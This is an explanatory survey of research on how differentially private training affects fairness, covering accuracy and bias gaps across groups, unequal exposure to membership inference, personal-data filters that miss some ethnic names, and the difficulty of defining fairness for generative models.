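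In an experiment on handwritten digits, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the training examples of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits at around 6,000 each. An ordinary network then recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s, while a private one, at ε = 6.23, recognised 77% and 98%. Clipping alone or noise alone gave 93% on the 8s, so most of the damage came from the combination. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, whose gradients averaged over 100 times the clipping limit. Clipping shortened each of these gradients to about the size of the noise in a single direction. Larger batches narrowed the accuracy gap but used more of the privacy budget, and longer training did not narrow it.

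Group size did not fully explain how private training affected accuracy. In a test on wildlife photographs, the private model did well on reptiles even though they were fairly rare. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one experiment in which accuracy fell by 7 points on the common classes and 68 on the scarce one. It also reports that on two datasets, Adult and Dutch, the minority did not always lose more accuracy. The effect seems to depend on how hard a group's data are to learn as well as on how many examples there are.

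### Whether careful training closes the gap

The private models in these experiments were often much less accurate than ordinary ones. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) suspected that the wide gaps came from weak models rather than privacy itself. They pre-trained a network with 72 million weights on 14 million public images of everyday things, then privately fine-tuned it to detect medical findings in chest X-rays. They measured how well it separated X-rays with a finding from those without it, using a score called AUC. On CheXpert, a set of 224,000 X-rays, its AUC was 89.2% at ε = 8, compared with 90.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. On a second set of 377,000 X-rays, the figures were 79.5% and 81.1%.

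Berrada and colleagues then measured how far the AUC for each combination of age, sex and race fell below the overall AUC. Averaged over 20 training runs, the shortfalls were about the same with and without privacy, for both large and small groups. But the differences varied more among small groups, so a particular small group could still do worse, and they warn that a group may need some minimum size. Their result is also hard to reconcile with Xu and Chen's proof that pre-training helps less when public and private data differ, because X-rays look very different from photographs of dolphins and cars. Xu and Chen's network had only two layers, and a much larger one may learn visual features that transfer better.

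Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested how much the accuracy gap between two groups depends on tuning settings such as the learning rate and batch size. They trained ordinary networks and private ones (ε = 5) on six datasets, trying up to 384 combinations of settings on each. With the settings that worked best for the ordinary network, the private network had a wider gap than the ordinary one on four of the six datasets. Settings chosen for private training raised overall accuracy on all six, but they narrowed the gap on only two of those four datasets and returned it to the ordinary network's level on only one.

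The choice of metric also mattered. On Adult, an income prediction dataset, private training widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC. On an employment dataset, it widened the gap between people with and without impaired vision in AUC but not in accuracy. The two metrics can differ because accuracy depends on the cutoff between a yes and a no, while AUC depends only on how the model ranks people. If private training lowers every score in one group by the same amount, the group's ranking and AUC stay the same, but more of its members fall below the cutoff, which can change its accuracy. Berrada and colleagues compared patient groups by AUC, so their finding does not show that the groups would get equally accurate diagnoses at a fixed cutoff.

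The ε that Demelius and colleagues report does not include the privacy loss from the trial runs. Citing an earlier study, they also note that very strict privacy can make groups more equal by bringing the model closer to random guessing for everyone. A small gap between groups is therefore a good result only if the model still performs well.

### Three ways a generative model can fail a group

A model that writes stories has no accuracy rate to compare across groups, so researchers have to choose another measure of harm. Private training might lower the quality of a model's output for a group, so that it writes clumsy sentences in a dialect it once handled well. It might make the model rely more on stereotypes, such as by always making nurses women. It might also make the model leave a group out, as when an image generator asked for a hundred faces draws nobody over 60.

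One of these harms can decrease while another increases. A model that never mentions a religion cannot stereotype its followers, and an image generator that stops producing the faces it draws worst may score better on average quality. Most studies measure only one of these three harms.

Private training lowers average text quality. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, fine-tuned five language models on three collections of text at four levels of privacy. Stronger privacy led to texts that were at least 77% shorter and at least 9% less grammatical, with at least 10% less variety in their word pairs. These figures are for whole models and aren't broken down by group, so they don't show which groups bear the loss.

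### Stereotypes after private fine-tuning

Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024), in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a model with 82 million weights, on Wikipedia text. They then gave it 468 prompts about men and 468 matching prompts about women, such as "The woman should work as a", and had a program score the completions for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1:

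| Model | Toxicity, prompts about men | Toxicity, prompts about women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.074 | 0.092 | 0.018 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.016 |
| Private, ε = 3 | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.052 |
| Private, ε = 10 | 0.052 | 0.131 | 0.079 |
| Private, ε = 20 | 0.081 | 0.167 | 0.087 |

The toxicity gap between completions about women and men was three to five times as wide after private fine-tuning as after ordinary fine-tuning, and Srivastava and colleagues conclude that differential privacy amplifies bias. Part of the widening comes from higher toxicity overall. Wikipedia is a polite source, and ordinary fine-tuning on it cut toxicity by more than half for both sexes, while the private models missed most of this improvement. Completions about women were 1.9 times as toxic as those about men after ordinary fine-tuning, and 1.8 times as toxic after private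 fine-tuning at ε = 3. However, the private models' completions about women were more toxic than before any fine-tuning, so private training did more than preserve existing toxicity.

The gap in the table is also widest where privacy is weakest, the opposite of what we would expect if noise caused it. Srivastava and colleagues measured gender bias in six ways and report that it generally fell as ε rose, with some spikes that they attribute to randomness in training. They trained with batches of only 16 passages, which makes the noise very large compared with what the model can learn from each step.

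For race and religion, the experiments measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to one that contradicted the stereotype. The share was 60.2% before fine-tuning, 57.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, and between 58.2% and 60.1% after private fine-tuning. On this test, private fine-tuning never made the model more stereotyped, but it reduced stereotyping less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

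Srivastava and colleagues attribute the gender result to clipping. Text with many female words produced larger gradients than text with many male words, and the difference grew under private training, so clipping removed more of what the model could learn from the female text. To reduce this effect, they add a copy of each training sentence with the genders swapped, using a list of 248 words, so that "the man works as a doctor" also appears as "the woman works as a doctor". In one test at ε = 50, the average toxicity difference was 0.027 without privacy, 0.098 with private training alone, and 0.065 with private training and swapped sentences. The swaps removed nearly half of the increase, and the model predicted text about as well as before.

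The swaps weaken the privacy guarantee unless the developer clips the gradients of the original sentence and its swapped copy as one. The copy contains nearly all the information in the original, so the pair otherwise counts as two units and the bound on ε for the sentence doubles. The method also needs a list of word pairs to swap. English has such lists for gendered words like "king" and "queen", but there are none for turning a sentence in one dialect into another or swapping one religion's customs for another's.

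### VaultGemma's stereotype scores

Srivastava's models had absorbed their stereotypes in ordinary pre-training, before any privacy applied. VaultGemma offers a test of private training from the first step. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, compared it with the 1-billion-weight Gemma 3 and the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2. On pairs of sentences that differ in whether they fit a stereotype, they counted how often each model gave the stereotypical one the higher probability. A score of 50 means no preference:

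| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion | Gemma 2, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, filling in a word | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 52.0 | 54.1 | 57.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| WinoBias, Type 1 | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| WinoBias, Type 2 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |

VaultGemma scored closest to neutral on four of the five. On the first, it differs from Gemma 3 by less than the two ordinary models differ from each other, so private training may not have caused the difference. The WinoBias Type 1 result is more striking, but it comes from only 396 pairs, so each score has a random error of about 2.5 points.

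Tenorio and colleagues suggest that clipping and noise smooth the model's probabilities, which weakens its bias towards stereotypes. Ramesh and colleagues found flatter probabilities after private fine-tuning, but flattening alone would hardly change these scores, because they record only which sentence is more probable, not by how much. If a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 30%, a flatter version might give them 45% and 35%, and the test would still count a preference for "he". Flattening could bring the score to 50 only by making the differences so small that random errors often reversed them.

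The two WinoBias tests suggest another explanation. In Type 1, identifying whom a pronoun refers to takes general knowledge, as in "The surgeon paid the cleaner because she had finished the work." In Type 2, grammar is enough, as in "The cleaner met the surgeon and thanked him." VaultGemma preferred the stereotypical pronoun in 199 of the 396 Type 1 pairs, about the rate expected by chance, but in 244 of the 396 Type 2 pairs, as often as the ordinary models did. It had evidently learned which jobs people associate with men and with women. It may have looked neutral on Type 1 because it could not tell whom the pronoun referred to, and so had no stereotype to apply. That would fit its poor reasoning scores, and would mean that the apparent gain in fairness reflected a loss of ability.

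The privacy guarantee also gives little reason to expect fewer stereotypes. It limits what a model learns from one sequence, but a link between nursing and women appears in millions of them. If anything, the noise should hide the rarer sentences that contradict the stereotype, which is how Srivastava and colleagues explain their results. Without a matching ordinary model, we can't tell from the comparison which effect is stronger.

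When the models wrote freely, the advantage mostly disappeared. Tenorio and colleagues had them complete prompts about men and women and about Black and white people, then used programs to rate the completions for sentiment and for how favourably they presented the person. In eight comparisons, VaultGemma had the smallest gap between groups three times and the largest twice. On one set of prompts, 3.0% of its completions about Black people were toxic, compared with 2.2% of those about white people. For Gemma 3, the figures were 5.3% and 3.2%. VaultGemma's gap was smaller partly because it wrote fewer toxic completions about both groups.

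Two further tests mainly showed that the models could not do the tasks. On multiple-choice questions with three options, where guessing gives 33%, VaultGemma was right 31–36% of the time, Gemma 3 34–41% and Gemma 2 45–50%. Their answers to questions designed to invite stereotypes were close to evenly balanced, but a model that picks answers at random would score perfectly on this measure. When asked to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data, all three models gave every defendant the same answer, which treats the races equally but is useless as a prediction.

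### Private image generators

In *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026) tested image diffusion models, which create a picture by removing random noise in steps. They pre-trained one model on 100,000 computer-rendered faces, then fine-tuned copies on two sets of real photographs. CelebA has about 200,000 pictures of celebrities, labelled with 40 attributes such as smiling. FairFace has about 108,000 pictures, labelled by race, gender and age.

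To measure quality for each group, they trained a classifier on the generated faces and tested it on real ones. If the generator draws older people badly, a classifier that has learned from its pictures will be poor at recognising older people. The table also gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower when they are more alike:

| | No privacy | ε = 10 | ε = 1 |
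|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, FID | 10.1 | 15.9 | 38.7 |
| CelebA, classifier's AUC | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| FairFace, FID | 12.2 | 31.2 | 62.4 |
| FairFace, classifier's AUC | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

On FairFace at ε = 10, rarer groups tended to lose more, with a correlation of −0.73 between a group's share of the photographs and its percentage loss of AUC. But the groups for people in their twenties and Latino people each made up more than 15% of the photographs and still lost over 20% of their AUC. On CelebA there was almost no correlation (−0.08), and the common attribute "smiling" was among those that lost a lot. Archbold and colleagues suggest that noise destroys features confined to a small part of the face, such as a smile, more easily than features spread across it.

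The correlation on FairFace also vanished at ε = 1, probably because the classifiers had almost stopped working, with an AUC of 0.51 that is barely better than guessing. If every group drops to about 0.5, a group that started at 0.90 loses 44% and one that started at 0.80 loses 38%. The percentage loss then reflects how well the generator worked for each group without privacy, so it can't show whether privacy hurt small groups more.

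Archbold and colleagues requested faces with the same mix of labels as the real photographs, which fixed each group's share of the output in advance. Their experiment can therefore show whether pictures of a group get worse, but not whether the group would disappear from the output.

### Synthetic tables

A statistics office or hospital that cannot publish its records may publish synthetic ones instead. A generator learns the patterns in the real table and produces invented rows, ideally with a differential privacy guarantee. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars et al., 2026) tests several such generators on nearly 490,000 records from a US census survey, with about ten white people for every Black person. For each group, it compares the real and synthetic distributions of every pair of attributes, such as education and income. An error of 5 means that, on average,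 5% of the rows would need different values for the two distributions to match.

Here are the errors for AIM, the generator that did best overall. The last three rows show a remedy that Andrey and colleagues tried, which trains a separate generator for each of the four groups:

| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everybody, no privacy | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
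| One for everybody, ε = 1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| One per group, no privacy | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| One per group, ε = 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| One per group, ε = 1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 8.5 |

Errors in the synthetic records were about three times as large for Black people as for white people, even without private training. A simpler generator had almost identical errors at ε = 1 and without privacy. Most of this gap therefore comes from the generators themselves, which can represent only a limited number of relationships between attributes. A single model tends to capture those that fit the majority.

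Private training made separate generators less effective at reducing error. Without privacy, they cut the error for Black men from 12.0 to 3.0, but at ε = 1 they cut it only from 8.6 to 8.1. As in a private survey, the same noise distorts smaller groups far more. At ε = 1, separate generators even made the synthetic records less useful for predicting Black women's income. When Andrey and colleagues trained a model on those records, its AUC for Black women was 2.7 points below that of a model trained on real records, compared with 1.9 points when one generator served everybody.

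Andrey and colleagues cite *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, 2022) as evidence that the noise added in private training usually helps larger groups but can have the opposite effect with some generators.

### Remedies, and a group that vanished

Since clipping does much of the harm in DP-SGD, several remedies change it. Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *SoftAdaClip*, replaced the sharp limit with a smooth one, multiplying each gradient by tanh(C / length). The result can never be longer than C, so the privacy proof still holds. With C = 1, the two rules compare as follows:

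| Original length | After ordinary clipping | After smooth clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Gradients near the limit end up as much as a quarter shorter than under ordinary clipping, while very long ones end up about the same length. An example with a very long gradient therefore has at most 31% more influence than one at the limit. Soleymani and colleagues object that ordinary clipping makes gradients of length 20 and 1,000 equal, but their rule makes them almost equal too. They also let the limit, C, adapt during training, following an earlier method. At ε = 8, the combination reduced gaps between groups by up to 87% compared with DP-SGD and by up to 48% compared with the adaptive limit alone, so the adaptive limit probably accounts for much of the improvement. All the tests were prediction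 tasks, such as estimating how long a patient would stay in hospital.

Another method, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, scales every gradient in a batch down by the same factor, which preserves their relative lengths. When Demelius and colleagues tuned both this method and standard DP-SGD, DPSGD-Global-Adapt had a smaller accuracy gap on two of their six datasets and seldom did harm.

It did much worse in an image generator. Kim, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *PFGuard*, trained generators on handwritten digits after rotating some of the images to make two groups and keeping one group scarce. They measured the imbalance in the output on a scale where 0 means equal shares and 0.71 means that one group is missing:

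| Method | ε | Imbalance | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generator | none | 0.46 | 32 |
| Private generator | 10 | 0.38 | 78 |
| Private, with extra weight on the scarce group | 13 | 0.04 | 107 |
| Private, with DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 10 | 0.71 | 127 |
| PFGuard | 10 | 0.24 | 84 |

Both the private generator and the ordinary one underrepresented the scarce group. With DPSGD-Global-Adapt, a method designed for fairness, the generator produced no images of that group, so a check of image quality alone would have left the group out.

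Giving extra weight to the scarce group restored the balance, but it weakened the privacy guarantee from ε = 10 to 13 and made the pictures much worse. Kim and colleagues explain why balance and privacy interfere with each other. If a developer multiplies a minority example's gradient by ten after clipping, the example has ten times the permitted influence and the guarantee fails. If the developer does this before clipping, clipping cuts the gradient back down and the extra weight is lost.

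PFGuard avoids this by separating the two steps:

1. Divide the training data into many separate parts and train one "teacher" model on each. The teachers learn to tell real images from generated ones.
2. Let each teacher draw the scarce group's images more often, so that it learns from balanced batches.
3. Combine the teachers' feedback, add noise, and train the generator on the result. Only the generator is released.

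An image can influence only one teacher, however often that teacher reuses it, so the noise needed for privacy stays the same. About a third of PFGuard's images came from the scarce group, compared with under a quarter of the plain private generator's. A classifier trained on PFGuard's images was still 92.7% accurate, and its error rates differed much less between groups.

In Kim and colleagues' results, the FID for the scarcest combination of digit and rotation improved from 101 to 72, while the FID for the most common one worsened from 96 to 115. To use the method, a developer must know which group each image belongs to, or estimate it from a balanced reference set, and must use no more teachers than the smallest group has members. Kim and colleagues ran this comparison on digits because private generators did so poorly on faces in the harder tests.

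### What researchers have not measured in language models

For language models, the most direct evidence about different kinds of users is still a small experiment from 2019. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained private and ordinary versions of a model with 10 million weights to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users. Both versions were just over 18% accurate overall, but the private one used a narrower range of words. It did worse than the ordinary one for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and much better for people with tiny vocabularies, many of whom posted mostly emojis and symbols. The researchers had replaced all of these with one placeholder that was trivial to predict. The privacy guarantee was weak, with ε above 10.

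No study appears to have measured how private training affects a language model's quality in different dialects or in languages with little training text. Speakers of those languages would be hurt most if the theory is right, but the size of the effect is hard to guess. In the digits experiment, two or three 8s per batch were too few. A language would supply that many sequences to each of VaultGemma's batches of 518,000 if it made up about one sequence in 220,000, or some 60 million tokens of the whole dataset. The real threshold is probably much higher, because a model has to learn far more to write a language than to recognise an 8, and VaultGemma's noise is spread over a billion weights. The risk may therefore not be limited to very rare languages.

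Anyone can download VaultGemma and measure how well it predicts text in Swahili or Scots, but a low score would prove little because there is no matching model trained without privacy to compare it with. A university laboratory could avoid this problem by fine-tuning the same small model with and without privacy on a mixture of dialects, as Srivastava and colleagues did with Wikipedia, and comparing the two versions' loss on each dialect.

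## Which groups are easier to attack or missed by privacy filters

Private training can make a model work less well for small groups. People in these groups may also get weaker protection, because attackers identify their records more easily or because privacy filters miss their names. Researchers usually measure exposure with membership inference, which performs poorly on average against large language models. Most of the evidence on groups comes from classifiers trained on tabular data. The studies of generative models cover unusual documents and low-resource languages, not ethnic groups.

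### How an average hides a small group

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 9,900 records from a large group and 100 from a small one. An attacker who guesses whether a record was in the training data is right 51% of the time for the large group and 90% of the time for the small one. The overall success rate is 0.99 × 51% + 0.01 × 90% ≈ 51.4%. The hospital could report that attacks are barely more accurate than random guessing, even though attacks on the small group usually succeed.

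Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, call this "privacy-washing". They worry about it because European law requires companies to show that a model does not count as personal data, and an average is the easiest evidence to offer.

An attack can also understate a group's risk by treating everybody alike. The simplest attack classifies a record as training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, Chang and Shokri (2020) tested this attack on a classifier trained on synthetic records. For the smallest group, the attack was right 52.9% of the time with one threshold for everybody and 61.8% of the time with a separate threshold for each group. A model's loss is usually higher for a group it fits badly, so a threshold that suits the majority works poorly for that group.

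Audits can also overstate the risk to small groups. Kulynych and colleagues tested several attacks on a model that ignored its training data, so no attack could do better than guessing. Chang and Shokri's attack picks whichever threshold works best in hindsight, and for a group of 50 records it seemed to be right about 52% of the time. The error grew as groups shrank, so an audit that ignores it will find small groups more exposed even when they aren't. Kulynych and colleagues still accept Chang and Shokri's main conclusions, which compare two models measured in the same way.

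### Unequal exposure in classifiers

*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) explains why small groups should be easier to attack. If a model learns about each group mainly from that group's own members, a record's effect on the model's prediction for that record is roughly inversely proportional to the group's size. A record in a group of 100 then has about ten times the effect of one in a group of 1,000.

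Kulynych and colleagues looked for this in real data, using an attack that had passed their test on the model that learned nothing. They trained 200 models of each type to predict income from 48,842 census records and high charges from 50,000 Texas hospital records, then compared the attack's success across racial groups. On the hospital data, a neural network with 32 neurons had the largest gaps. Almost every pair of groups differed, though the attack's overall success rate was only about 53%. On the census data, a smaller network showed statistically clear differences between groups even though the overall success rate was just 50.2%. Differences that small have little practical importance, but they show that a low overall success rate does not rule out gaps between groups. Logistic regression, a simpler kind of model, showed no clear differences on either dataset.

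Differential privacy limits an attacker's success equally for every group. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of being right cannot exceed 73% for anyone, so no group's risk can be more than 23 points above another's. At ε = 10, the guarantee permits almost any gap. Private logistic regression showed no significant gaps in Kulynych's real data, but neither did ordinary logistic regression. In Kulynych's tests on invented data, private training clearly narrowed the gaps, even at ε = 10, but lowered accuracy by 5 to 45 points.

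Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, measured the gap in exposure between groups that remains after DP-SGD. Their attack sets a separate threshold for each record, which requires many models trained with and without that record. Testing 600 records one at a time, with 400 models each, would take 240,000 models. They instead trained 400 in total and chose at random which records each model was trained on. The table gives the gap between the most and least exposed groups, in percentage points of the attacker's advantage over guessing. An advantage of 4 points means the attacker is right 52% of the time.

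| Dataset | Ordinary training | DP-SGD, ε = 10 | DP-SGD with group limits, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4.92 | 3.54 | 2.92 |
| Census income | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Law school | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Photographs of faces | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.74 |

Private training narrowed the gap on all four datasets. With an older method that used a single threshold, the gap on the digits data would have appeared to widen, from 2.45 points under ordinary training to 2.63 under DP-SGD. But the gaps are small, and the "groups" in the digits data are the ten numerals, not people.

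The last column shows the remedy Yang and colleagues propose. They found that the groups contributing most to each gradient step were also the most exposed. Their version of DP-SGD estimates each group's contribution, with added noise, then lowers the clipping limit for groups that contribute a lot and raises it for those that contribute little. This lowered accuracy by about two points on the two image datasets and barely lowered it on the tabular ones.

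Clipping already limits what a model learns from groups it fits badly. Yang and colleagues' remedy would clip some of these groups harder, which could conflict with efforts to equalise accuracy. In their tests, the harder clipping did not worsen gaps in the models' predictions, but it did not fix the gaps that DP-SGD had left.

### Unusual records in generated text

Text generators can also expose some records more than others. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on collections that included hospital discharge summaries, social media posts about drug side effects and EU legislation, then used it to generate synthetic documents. An attacker who saw only the synthetic text had to judge whether a particular real document had been in the training data.

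Without privacy protection, unusual documents from the EU collection were much easier to identify as training documents than randomly chosen ones. An attack that falsely flagged at most 5% of outside documents found 50% of the unusual training documents and 12% of the random ones. In a looser comparison across three collections, however, unusual documents were easier to attack only in the EU one.

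Differential privacy reduced the attack's average AUC on unusual documents from 0.80 to 0.59. Sun and colleagues conclude that it protected unusual documents less than random ones. Their most direct test of this used the posts about side effects at ε = 4. The attack found 7% of the unusual posts and 3% of the random ones. That difference could be due to chance, although the unusual posts ranked higher overall.

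Sun and colleagues also report that a tenth of the documents carried about 40% of the leakage that remained under privacy protection. This is weak evidence that leakage is concentrated in certain documents, because if no document leaked anything and the scores were normally distributed noise, the top tenth would still hold about 44% of the positive total. The remaining AUC of 0.59 may also be partly luck. For each setting, they picked the best of 32 attack scores after seeing the results, and with only 100 synthetic releases per setting, the best score could come close to 0.6 even if all 32 were useless.

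Sun and colleagues could not use features such as length, rare phrases or near-copies elsewhere in the data to predict which documents would leak. Their groups had at most 71 documents, too few to detect a moderate link between these features and leakage. They defined the groups by unusual content or rare combinations of labels, not by ethnicity or sex, though a patient with an uncommon set of illnesses could belong to one of them.

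### Languages with little training text

Speakers of a scarce language are a clearer example of a social group. In *Shared Path*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested memorisation in 95 languages, using models with public training data. They sampled up to 50,000 passages per language, gave a model the start of each, and checked how closely it reproduced the rest.

Many languages with little training text were memorised less than common ones, though Feldman's theory of rare examples might suggest the opposite. But when Luo and colleagues compared only languages that the model represents in similar ways, those with less training text tended to be memorised more. In one model, the correlation between a language's amount of training text and its rate of exact memorisation was −0.13 across all languages and −0.24 among similar ones. For a measure based on the probability of the correct ending,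 the correlations were −0.36 and −0.56.

One possible reason is that a model must be able to write a language fairly well before it can reproduce long passages in it. If a language has little training data but is closely related to one with a lot, the model could learn to write it with help from the related language and then memorise its few documents. The model could not do this for a scarce language with no such relative, so speakers of that language would have more privacy but a worse model.

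The evidence for unequal risk is modest, because the correlation is weak (−0.24) and the result depends on how similar two languages must be to count as related. Luo and colleagues measured memorisation of web text in general, so their results don't show that phone numbers or addresses leak more often in scarce languages.

### Names that filters miss

Many developers filter personal information out of text before training on it, and the filter may recognise some people's names better than others'. Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022), in *Behind the Mask*, tested Amazon Comprehend, Google's Data Loss Prevention service and Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft. They put thousands of names into 32 sentences adapted from customer service chats and counted how often each tool failed to detect them. They assigned a first name to an ethnic group if more than 75% of the people with that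 name said they belonged to it. For members of the US Congress, they used full names and grouped the members by how they described themselves.

| Names | Amazon, % missed | Google, % missed | Presidio, % missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage applicants, Asian and Pacific Islander | 38.2 | 51.2 | 29.2 |
| Mortgage applicants, white | 25.3 | 18.6 | 25.8 |
| New York babies, Black | 28.9 | 56.3 | 32.6 |
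| New York babies, white | 26.9 | 29.2 | 25.9 |
| Members of Congress, Asian and Pacific Islander | 23.0 | 12.1 | 11.7 |
| Members of Congress, Black | 15.2 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Members of Congress, white or other | 12.1 | 6.7 | 7.7 |

The mortgage comparison is the fairest, because Mansfield and colleagues chose Asian and white names that were about equally common. Google's tool missed the Asian names nearly three times as often as the white ones. The New York names were not matched this way, so name rarity may explain part of the gap there. In a matched sample, Google's tool missed Black and white names about equally often (18.1% and 18.5%), though the sample contained only 20 Black names. Presidio missed 29.5% of the Black names and 20.0% of the white ones.

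The Amazon and Google tools also performed differently on male and female names. In the New York data, the miss rate for each sex differed from the overall rate by an average of 3.2 points for Amazon and 4.4 for Google. Presidio's difference was 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

If a developer had cleaned training text with the 2022 version of Google's tool, it would have missed about 512 of every 1,000 mentions of the Asian first names, compared with 186 of the white ones, and a model could then have memorised them. These tools may have improved in the four years since, so the figures don't show how well current filters work, and they cover only English sentences. They are still a good reason to test any filter on names from different groups and languages before relying on it.

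DP-SGD does not have this weakness, because it protects every training sequence without having to recognise a name.

### When fairness methods weaken privacy

A developer may try to help a small group by requiring the model to make errors at the same rate for everyone. Chang and Shokri found that this can expose the group it is meant to help. Their smallest group had about 50 of the 2,500 invented records, about half of them used for training. They trained one neural network normally and another under equalised odds:

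| Smallest group | Ordinary model | Fair model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training records | 47.8% | 81.2% |
| Accuracy on new records | 41.6% | 53.8% |
| Attacker's success rate | 60.7% | 68.3% |

The fair model improved much more on the training records than on new ones, which suggests that it met the requirement largely by memorising the few examples it had. The attacker's success rate hardly changed for the other groups.

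On real law school records, the constraint raised the attacker's success rate from 71.1% to 81.8% for white students with the unfavourable outcome, who made up 2.7% of the records. The model's accuracy on new students in that group rose only from 10.8% to 11.8%. The loss of privacy depended on how much the model could memorise. The constraint barely affected privacy with small decision trees, but with large ones the attacker's success rate for this group reached 95.5%.

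Another way to equalise error rates is to adjust the finished model's predictions without retraining it. In Chang and Shokri's test, this lowered the attacker's success rate for the smallest group from 63.9% to 55.0%, but it didn't give that group a better model. It equalised error rates by making predictions worse for a larger group, whose accuracy on training records fell from 85.6% to 48.4%.

Suleymanov and colleagues tested five fairness methods on ten versions of six real tabular datasets and on one synthetic dataset. Small groups were consistently easier to attack. Some fairness methods reduced their exposure, while others moved the risk between groups. One of the methods that reduced exposure trains a series of classifiers, adjusting the penalty for errors each time until the groups' error rates match. The same general approach increased exposure in Chang and Shokri's experiments.

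Cresswell's partial explanation is that fairness training makes a model treat groups more alike, which helps defend against an attacker who uses one rule for everybody but can help an attacker who knows each person's group. That doesn't settle the disagreement, because Suleymanov and colleagues also attacked each group separately. They attribute the mixed results to the type of model, the size of the group and the choice of method.

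Kulynych and colleagues proved that if a fairness method equalises some feature of the model's behaviour across groups, and the equality also holds on new data, then an attacker who uses only that feature cannot do much better against one group than another, though an attacker who uses a different feature still can. On the Texas hospital data, requiring equal rates of positive predictions created a gap in exposure to attack between racial groups that the ordinary model did not have.

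Deleting a vulnerable group's records does not solve the problem either. Cresswell notes that the risk then shifts to another group, and the model loses what it had learned about the people removed.

These results on fairness methods all come from classifiers. For language models, the nearest equivalent is to show the model a scarce dialect's documents more often so that it learns the dialect better. Hayes and colleagues found that repeated passes through the data make membership inference easier, so the extra repetition would probably expose the people who wrote those documents.

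## How hard fairness is to define, measure and enforce in generative models

A developer trying to make a classifier fair knows which error rates to equalise, although doing so may expose small groups to attack. For a model that generates text or images, someone first has to decide what equal treatment would mean.

### Why one definition does not fit open-ended output

Kearns illustrates the difficulty with a prompt that begins "Dr. Hanson studied the patient's chart carefully, and then". A reasonable rule would require the model to call Dr. Hanson "he" and "she" about equally often, since a model that nearly always wrote "he" would reinforce the stereotype that doctors are men. But the same reasoning applies to nurses, pilots, carpenters and professors, so the developer would need a rule for every occupation, and those rules would cover only pronouns. Using each pronoun half the time would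 also be a mistake in some contexts, such as when the prompt mentions Dr. Hanson's beard or describes a player in the Women's National Basketball Association.

Kearns's other example is tone, since a model might write about women with slightly less enthusiasm than about men. No single passage would reveal this, so someone would have to detect a small average difference across many passages on different subjects. When he wrote in 2023, software for rating sentiment mostly made coarse distinctions, such as whether a business article was good or bad news for a company.

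People can disagree about what counts as fair even when the results are easy to count. Xiang (2024), in *Fairness & Privacy in an Age of Generative AI*, cites a Bloomberg analysis in which women made up 3% of generated images of judges, although 34% of US judges are women. One person might want the generator to match the real 34%, and another might want 50%, so that the images don't suggest that judges are usually men. Both would agree that 3% is too low, so a developer can fix some failures without settling on a definition of fairness.

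Counting can also miss bias, because a generator could draw women as half of all judges and still portray them in a stereotyped way. Xiang, who heads AI ethics at Sony, asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for a "judge" and got a stern man in a black robe and white wig, with Western columns behind him. When she asked for an "East Asian female judge", the columns became sliding doors, the robe turned white, and the judge was smiling and wearing make-up and jewellery. Specifying an American judge in a Western courtroom removed only some of these changes.

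Xiang calls this a representational harm, as opposed to an allocative harm, in which somebody loses a job, a loan or their freedom. Most research on bias in generative models concerns representational harms, but US anti-discrimination law doesn't directly protect against them.

### The case that a general-purpose model cannot be fair

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) tried to apply the established definitions of fairness to language models and concluded that none can make a general-purpose model fair.

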